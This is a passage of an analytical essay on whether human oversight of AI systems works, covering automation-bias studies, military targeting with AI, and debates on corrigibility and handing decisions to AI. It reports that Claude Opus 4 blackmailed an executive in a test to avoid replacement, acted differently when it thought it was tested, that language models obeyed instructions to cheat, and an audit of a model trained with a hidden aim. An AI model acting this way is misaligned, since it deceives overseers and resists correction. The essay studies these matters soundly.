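Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

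Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

### When the machine is wrong

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, while others required officials to have discretion or to contribute meaningfully to the decision. He concluded that the policies relied on an ability people mostly lack, since experiments had repeatedly found that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

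Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume that all is well when it gives no warning, instead of checking other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students in a simulated cockpit watched a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that told them what needed attention and was usually right. When the computer failed to mention a problem, the students who had it responded to the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

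Expertise helps people oversee AI systems, but not enough. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
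| Extensive | 82% | 45% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. They would presumably have rated many of them correctly without it.

Warning people about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it either. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and his colleagues gave chatbot advice to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those who received sound advice. Article 14's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias may therefore achieve little by itself.

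Adding a second person does not necessarily help either. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss what the computer missed and to follow its wrong instructions. This finding may not apply to Article 14's rule on confirming matches, because the rule requires each person to check separately, while the crews worked together. The experiment also doesn't establish that sharing the work made crew members feel less responsible, since they may have trusted the same computer for the same reasons.

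Another of Skitka's experiments, also published in 2000, gives better evidence that responsibility matters. People who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than people who didn't. This fits the finding that accountability improves judgement when people know about it before they start.

Some apparent deference to machines may be ordinary deference to advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2023 that people in the Netherlands, including civil servants, were no more likely to follow a recommendation from an algorithm than the same one from a human expert.

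The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 review in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to worsen the AI's results when the AI was more accurate, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more overseers will be less accurate than the systems they oversee.

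### Six buttons or one

If people override machines badly, a designer might give them less to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects overseers' accuracy and sense of responsibility.

The study's 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone's flight. After 30 seconds, a sound warned of a critical situation, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some could choose any of the six. For others, a simulated AI system had greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from.

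In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience a failure. They then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood the situation less well. Ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions.

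Participants with one action also chose correctly more often and decided faster. This is weak evidence of good oversight, because clicking the only available button was always right in the flights that counted. The software could have flown the drone at least as well without them. They could reject its choice but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

It is more surprising that people with two actions to choose from did no better than people with six. If only one action was correct, guessing would have succeeded half the time with two options and a sixth of the time with six. Faas and colleagues note that their system always removed the least suitable options. People may have been able to reject those options anyway, in which case removing them left the difficult part of the choice unchanged.

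Nobody could have prevented the final crash, so under Naumov and Tao's definition no participant was responsible for it, regardless of how many buttons she had. Yet participants who had seen two or more buttons, and so appeared to have a choice, felt more responsible than those who had seen one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which make an overseer feel responsible without giving her a real chance to prevent harm.

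Participants who felt less responsible did not significantly change how responsible they held the system's developer, so responsibility seems to have shrunk rather than shifted to the developer. Whether it shifted to the AI system is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the system did not change, but the results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

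The experiment measured how people divide responsibility between themselves, a machine and its maker. It didn't test numbing, since the only loss was a single imaginary drone. It also can't show whether people who feel less responsible become careless, because participants rated their responsibility only after the last flight. People may feel differently about deaths than about drone crashes that hurt no one, and few participants are likely to have had any experience of the job.

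### The nearest person gets the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the reverse problem, in which an overseer has little control but receives most of the blame. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

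A good but imperfect example is a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car owned by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised that she was a pedestrian crossing its path. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking at her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

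Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly and doing too little about drivers who grew complacent.

Unlike the drone's overseers in the final flight, Vasquez could have prevented the harm by watching the road, so it is wrong to treat her as merely a scapegoat. But her job was to stay alert for hours while a machine did almost everything, and psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at this. Elish's idea describes where blame may fall after an accident, but not how often that happens or how responsible operators feel beforehand.

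### Asking a machine to cheat

Overseers sometimes want harm to happen, or at least want the profit that comes with it. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and their colleagues studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, which they published in *Nature* in 2025.

In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine report it. The results depended greatly on the type of instruction participants could give the machine.

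| How participants reported the roll | Share who stayed honest (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if it is 1, report 6" | 75% |
| Chose examples of honest or dishonest reports for the machine to learn from | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | 12–16% |

The dial let people ask for profit without spelling out a lie. Similarly, the dictators who avoided learning the receiver's payoff could keep the extra dollar without knowingly taking it from someone. The instructions in the dial experiments ranged from an explicit lie to a general goal, but the experiments measured cheating, so they can't show whether people using the dial felt less responsible or had just found a more comfortable way to be dishonest.

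Köbis and his colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. Participants didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the machines complied more often. The language models carried out fully dishonest instructions from about 60% to well over 90% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Human agents did so roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though honesty could cost them money.

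Warnings in the models' instructions reduced this, and worked best when they explicitly forbade the specific kind of cheating. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which companies have since replaced with more capable ones, so the rates may now differ. The stakes were also small, and no identifiable person lost anything. An agency that replaced reluctant staff with obedient software would still lose one safeguard, because subordinates can stop a bad instruction by refusing to carry it out.

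### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war, with more than 100 children killed. Other counts are higher, including the Iranian state media figure of 168 children and 14 adults, cited by Egypt Independent.

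*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. In April, investigators gave their findings to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. The Pentagon had still not published the findings in October, when *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to wait until after the midterm elections. Most of what the public has learned about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

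The fullest such account is a Bloomberg investigation from September. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that goes further than the findings. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as military. By 2017 new walls separated the school from the neighbouring base. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database.

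The Pentagon had cut about 90% of the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. At Central Command their number fell from ten to one, and none of them reviewed the site before the strike. The failures involved several organisations, and the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* lists Central Command and two intelligence agencies among those under investigation.

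### What part AI had

Central Command plans strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the system cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes. It includes Anthropic's model Claude (Defense One, 2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before.

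That is one target every 86 seconds. Staff could have had longer than that to check the school, because many people work at once and planners may have prepared some targets earlier. But Bloomberg's sources said that staff had much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts.

No one has established whether AI selected the school. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary assessment that the site was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. It also quotes officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's sources blamed people who had maintained the data poorly. No one has publicly shown that Claude handled information about the site.

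Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave no warning about Minab. This is the reported finding closest to automation bias. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that the company didn't think it was providing. The students in the simulated cockpit made a similar mistake when they assumed nothing was wrong because the computer gave no alert. Palantir later added a feature to Maven that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed.

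Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions on targets, according to Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war*. A human may have made the final decision on the Minab strike, but that did not protect the children. Someone who approved the strike from the outdated file would have had the power to stop it but no obvious reason to. Comparing recent satellite images with older ones would have given them a reason, but Semafor reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

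Just Security mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If those reports are right, the failure was partly a choice, because somebody knew the file might be wrong and accepted the risk. The unpublished investigation might settle this. No public evidence shows how responsible the people who approved the target felt, or whether the pace of the campaign had reduced their concern for civilians.

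On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including experts from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, but none representing the Pentagon or Palantir.

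### Targeting in Gaza and Somalia

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval." The Israeli army denied that the system chose targets and said that analysts had to examine each one independently. The role this officer described resembles that of the drone overseers who had one button, although people on Lavender's list could die, and the account is one person's testimony.

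Figures from Somalia allow a rough comparison of strikes before and after the American military introduced an early version of Maven there in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the system reduced harm to civilians. The first two rows below come from the monitoring group Airwars, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

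| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. The average strike also became somewhat deadlier, but AI may not be the reason, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. The Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare those with the rest. Maven could have added to the deaths by making some of the extra strikes possible, even if the people approving each strike were as careful as before.

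## Whether to rely on human oversight of powerful AI systems

If human overseers often miss an AI system's errors, an institution could keep them in charge anyway, let the system make some of their decisions, or stop using the system until the institution has shown that its overseers catch enough errors. Each option has serious defenders, and one person may favour different options for different decisions.

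### Keeping people in charge

Askell and Carlsmith make one of the most detailed arguments for human authority over AI in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave and which the company uses in training. They ask Claude not to undermine people's ability to stop, correct or retrain it, even when it is confident that those people are wrong. They argue that training is imperfect, so a model might have harmful values without anyone realising, and that people can't yet check those values well enough to trust the model's judgement over their own.

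Their argument compares four cases.

| | The model accepts correction | The model resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Its values are good | Little lost | Perhaps no catastrophe, but only by luck |
| Its values are bad | People can avert a disaster | Possible catastrophe |

This argument doesn't require people to be good overseers. Let q be the chance that the model's values are bad, d the chance that overseers notice in time, L the loss they would then prevent, and k the loss from wrongly overruling a model whose values are good. Keeping people in charge is better if

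q × d × L > (1 − q) × k

Whether human oversight is worthwhile depends on the probability that a model has bad values (q), the loss it would then cause if unchecked (L), and the loss from making a good model defer (k). If overseers notice a bad model's harmful actions one time in ten, oversight is worthwhile when q exceeds about 1% if L is 1,000 times k, and when q exceeds 50% if L is ten times k. Askell and Carlsmith assume k is small, since they expect to "lose very little" by making a good model defer. An overseer who neglects distant victims makes k larger, because she may repeatedly overrule a model that would have protected them.

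There is good evidence that a model's values are hard to check. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. It did so 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that the situation was a test. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Newer models may do better, but their testers face the same difficulty.

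Askell and Carlsmith give people more power to stop Claude than to command it. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would, but it shouldn't use lies or sabotage to keep people from stopping it. Askell and Carlsmith admit they may be imposing controls they would regret if they could verify that the model was trustworthy, and they plan to give it more autonomy as trust grows.

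OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the developers' limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should also consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the circumstances of the people they affect.

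These aims could conflict if the fumigant agency used such a model to draft its licences, because the agency wants the grain and the handlers aren't the model's users. The licence would be a difficult case, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in such cases.

Defenders of human authority also appeal to legitimacy. Citizens can vote out a minister or take an agency to court, and they may reasonably want to keep that power even if a machine would decide better. The argument is weaker for people abroad who handle an exported fumigant and cannot vote in the exporting country. They would still lose something if a machine decided, because their government can now complain to an official who has the authority to reverse the decision.

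Pope Leo XIV (2026) warned in an address to AI scientists, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, that giving AI systems legal personhood, as some have proposed, could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity" (English wording from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). Arendt made much the same complaint about bureaucracy when she called it rule by nobody.

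### Handing over some decisions

In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once an AI system can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than any person. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

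Supporters of this view often mention self-driving cars. Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over nearly 57 million miles its cars had about 80% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in the result, but if it is even roughly right, requiring human drivers means accepting avoidable injuries.

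Some official decisions also look worse than a machine's. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues compared New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions of who would fail to return to court. They estimated that following the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. A judge might object that she also considered a defendant's job or children, which the comparison left out.

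That objection shows when "measurably worse" is hard to establish. Almost everyone wants fewer car crashes, and a taxi company completes enough journeys to measure its crash rate. The fumigant board has no agreed measure. A machine might forecast the deaths better than the analysts, but a better forecast can't establish how many deaths the grain is worth. The case for handing decisions to a machine is strongest when people agree on the goal, the same decision comes up thousands of times, and the results arrive soon enough to show whether the person or the machine was right.

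Other executives attacked the idea of a wider handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that many people in AI safety expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

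Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said efficiency and security could never justify sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He opposes AI governing society, but thinks AI that completes tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

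His distinction is useful but hard to apply inside an agency. Searching hospital reports for poisonings is a task, while deciding whose deaths count is part of governing. Yet an agency could hand over much of its governing without deciding to. If the system ranks a thousand licences and the board has time to discuss only the top twenty, whoever designed the ranking has in effect decided the other 980.

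### A check in name only

Some critics think both sides assume too much about the human overseer. After reviewing policies on human oversight, Ben Green proposed in 2022 that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan.

The reasoning is that a check that doesn't work can be worse than none. For example, a minister might approve a riskier system because she has heard that a person will review its output, and the engineers might test it less thoroughly for the same reason. If people then die, the reviewer takes the blame. Leo XIV wants people to keep control of decisions about life, liberty and force, but he said their oversight must be "effective, informed and responsible", and called for independent supervision and clear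 ways to hold people to account.

An agency could test its overseers much as airports test baggage screeners. Airport software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Suppose the agency hides known errors among the system's outputs, and its overseers catch all of the first 59. If they caught only 95% of errors, the chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so the agency could be fairly confident that they catch more than 95%. To be equally confident that they catch more than 99%, it would need them to catch 299 in a row.

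The test would have to resemble the real job, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Overseers may therefore miss a larger share of errors as AI systems improve and errors become rarer. For the fumigant board, some of the planted errors should involve deaths abroad, and the death tolls should vary, so that the agency can see whether its overseers react differently to 10 deaths than to 1,000.

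Even with extensive testing, a person cannot review every step of a system that acts continuously. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each reply would save her no time, but if she only looks at monthly patterns, she may discover too late that it has been sharing unpublished results. The paper recommends that she set rules in advance, including when the secretary must stop and ask her, then inspect what it did and revise the rules.

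The fumigant agency could similarly require its system to stop whenever it predicts that a licence would cause more than one death in any country. Officials would write that rule once, with time to think, instead of relying on their feelings about each new forecast. But if they forget to include deaths abroad, the omission will affect every licence. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets the rules owes people an explanation for what follows, even if she isn't at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

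A company's own rules for its model don't meet the demand for proof. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about Facebook posts, objects that Anthropic's constitution directs the model but gives its users no assurance or recourse.

Shelving the system could also do harm, because the same eight officials would go on renewing licences while hospital reports go unread, and some handlers might die whom the system would have saved. So the agency should compare the supervised system with what it does now, rather than with perfect oversight.

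Companies also argue that somebody else will build the technology anyway. Askell and Carlsmith call Anthropic's work on a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Like Boris Johnson's defence of arms sales, this argument depends on what rivals would do.

### Would an AI system care more about distant victims?

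Evidence that large death tolls barely move many officials is a reason for less human oversight only if the AI system would give distant victims more weight. The agency that employs the officials also chooses the system and writes its instructions. If the agency tells the system to save as many tonnes of grain per dollar as possible, deaths abroad will not affect the system's decisions, whatever the underlying model would output if asked about them. Removing the overseer would remove a person who might have noticed the omission but leave in place the people who wrote the instructions.

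The consequences also depend on what the overseer can do. An official who neglects distant deaths will mostly fail to stop harmful licences, and removing a veto she never uses saves nobody. Less oversight would help the handlers only if she would otherwise have blocked something that protects them, for instance by deleting the system's recommendation that masks be compulsory.

Tests of how language models value lives are few, and they don't settle whether models do better than people. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of people saved in different countries, and worked out what values would best explain the choices. For quantities of a good, including lives, they fitted a logarithmic curve:

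U(n) = a × ln(n) + b

On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 1,000 adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 100,000, although the second step involves 100 times as many people. Slovic finds similar flattening in people. But Mazeika's team inferred the curve from how consistently the models chose, so it may be weaker evidence of how much a model would spend to save the thousandth life.

The same experiments suggested that GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted this. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued later in 2025 that such preferences came largely from forcing the model to choose, because it mostly declined to favour either side when allowed to. Since a small change in the question can alter the answer this much, an agency would need to test the system with the agency's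 own instructions.

Training can also add biases that the official doesn't have. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did, mainly because of the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Such a bias would protect the handlers if the fumigant's licence lapses unless somebody renews it, but would lead to their deaths if the licence renews automatically.

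Dividing the work among several AI agents may bring back some of the problems of committees. In a 2025 experiment, Anita Keshmirian and colleagues had language models judge moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three. After discussion, the groups found it more acceptable to harm one person directly for the benefit of others. In another experiment that year, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that several models trained to reason at length contributed less to a shared fund than ordinary models did. Neither experiment varied an agent's chance of affecting the outcome, which Falk and colleagues did in their experiment with mice, so neither shows whether AI agents do more harm when their choices are less likely to affect the outcome.

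Groups of AI agents also lack one advantage of a human board, which is more likely than a single official to include someone who would ask about masks. Eight copies of one model may all ask or all stay silent, so they may be no better than one copy. Askell and Carlsmith similarly warn that a model's errors can repeat across many conversations.

### Many hands as a safeguard

Dividing work can hide who is responsible for a harm, but it also gives many people a chance to refuse. Askell and Carlsmith point out that people trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could do the work instead. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and his supporters seized the government quarter of Berlin. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers held a general strike, and Kapp gave up after about four days.

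Suppose an operation needs 300 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If a single AI model does all their work and has the same 1% chance of refusing, the operation goes ahead 99% of the time.

This argument exaggerates the protection that people provide, because it assumes that one refusal stops everything. A commander can usually replace a reluctant subordinate, and the massacre at Józefów went ahead without the policemen who stepped out. People also have to recognise the harm before they can refuse to contribute to it. The officials who ignored Kapp knew he was attempting a coup, but an engineer at General Motors who thought that stalling was an inconvenience saw no reason to refuse. Relying on many people's cooperation therefore protects better against an open coup than against ten deaths recorded in an appendix.

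Automating the work could still leave the agency with fewer people who might object. An analyst who reads hospital reports all day might protest, leak them or resign, but a system that extracts the totals will do none of these unless someone has designed it to object. Language models have also been more willing than people to follow instructions to cheat.

Anthropic's answer is to train Claude to think of itself as one or many of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed. Askell and Carlsmith want it to refuse to help with them "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." A model that refused 99% of the time would object much more reliably than most people.

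However, whoever can correct a model's bad values can also train away its good ones, whereas a general can't quickly retrain his soldiers' consciences. Askell and Carlsmith partly anticipate this by exempting Claude from supporting correction by thieves who steal the model, or by a faction inside Anthropic that bypasses the company's official processes. That doesn't help if the official process itself approves the harm, as it does when the fumigant board votes. Claude could still decline to draft the licence, but it shouldn't resist retraining that would make it more willing next time. More human control over the model therefore means less protection from the people in control, unless someone outside the company can see and challenge what they do.

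### What evidence would settle the disagreements

Much of this argument is about facts that researchers could establish.

| What people disagree about | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether overseers catch enough errors | Hidden test errors in their ordinary work, with different death tolls at home and abroad |
| Whether anyone can verify a model's values | Audits of models with planted flaws, by teams who don't know what the flaws are |
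| Whether AI systems neglect distant victims less than officials do | The same files for both, with the system following the agency's real instructions |
| Whether a weak check is worse than none | Telling some managers, chosen at random, that a person will review a system, and comparing how much risk they accept |
| Whether AI models can replace human refusal | The same improper orders for staff and for models, with the models tested again after retraining by someone who wants obedience |

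Researchers have made some progress on verifying the values of AI systems. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Most governments and customers, like the fourth team, can only question a model. A planted aim may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident, since the teams knew there was something to look for.

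An agency could test fairly cheaply whether an AI system responds more than officials do to the number of distant victims. It could take the files for a hundred old export licences, remove the outcomes, and change the expected deaths from 10 to 1,000 in a random selection of them. Officials alone, the system alone, and both together would then assess the files. If the system responded much more to the extra deaths than the officials did, even when instructed to increase exports, there would be a good case for giving its recommendations more weight. If its response to the extra deaths disappeared under those instructions, reducing human oversight would only make the agency's existing priorities harder to challenge.

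Researchers can't settle from evidence how many lives self-government is worth, but they can estimate how many are at stake. For a year, the fumigant agency could record what the system would have done with each licence, without acting on it, and estimate the deaths under the system's decisions and under the agency's. Many people would keep the decision with humans if that meant two more deaths a year, and fewer would if it meant 2,000 more. The agency could ask the handlers, who might answer differently from the exporting country's voters.
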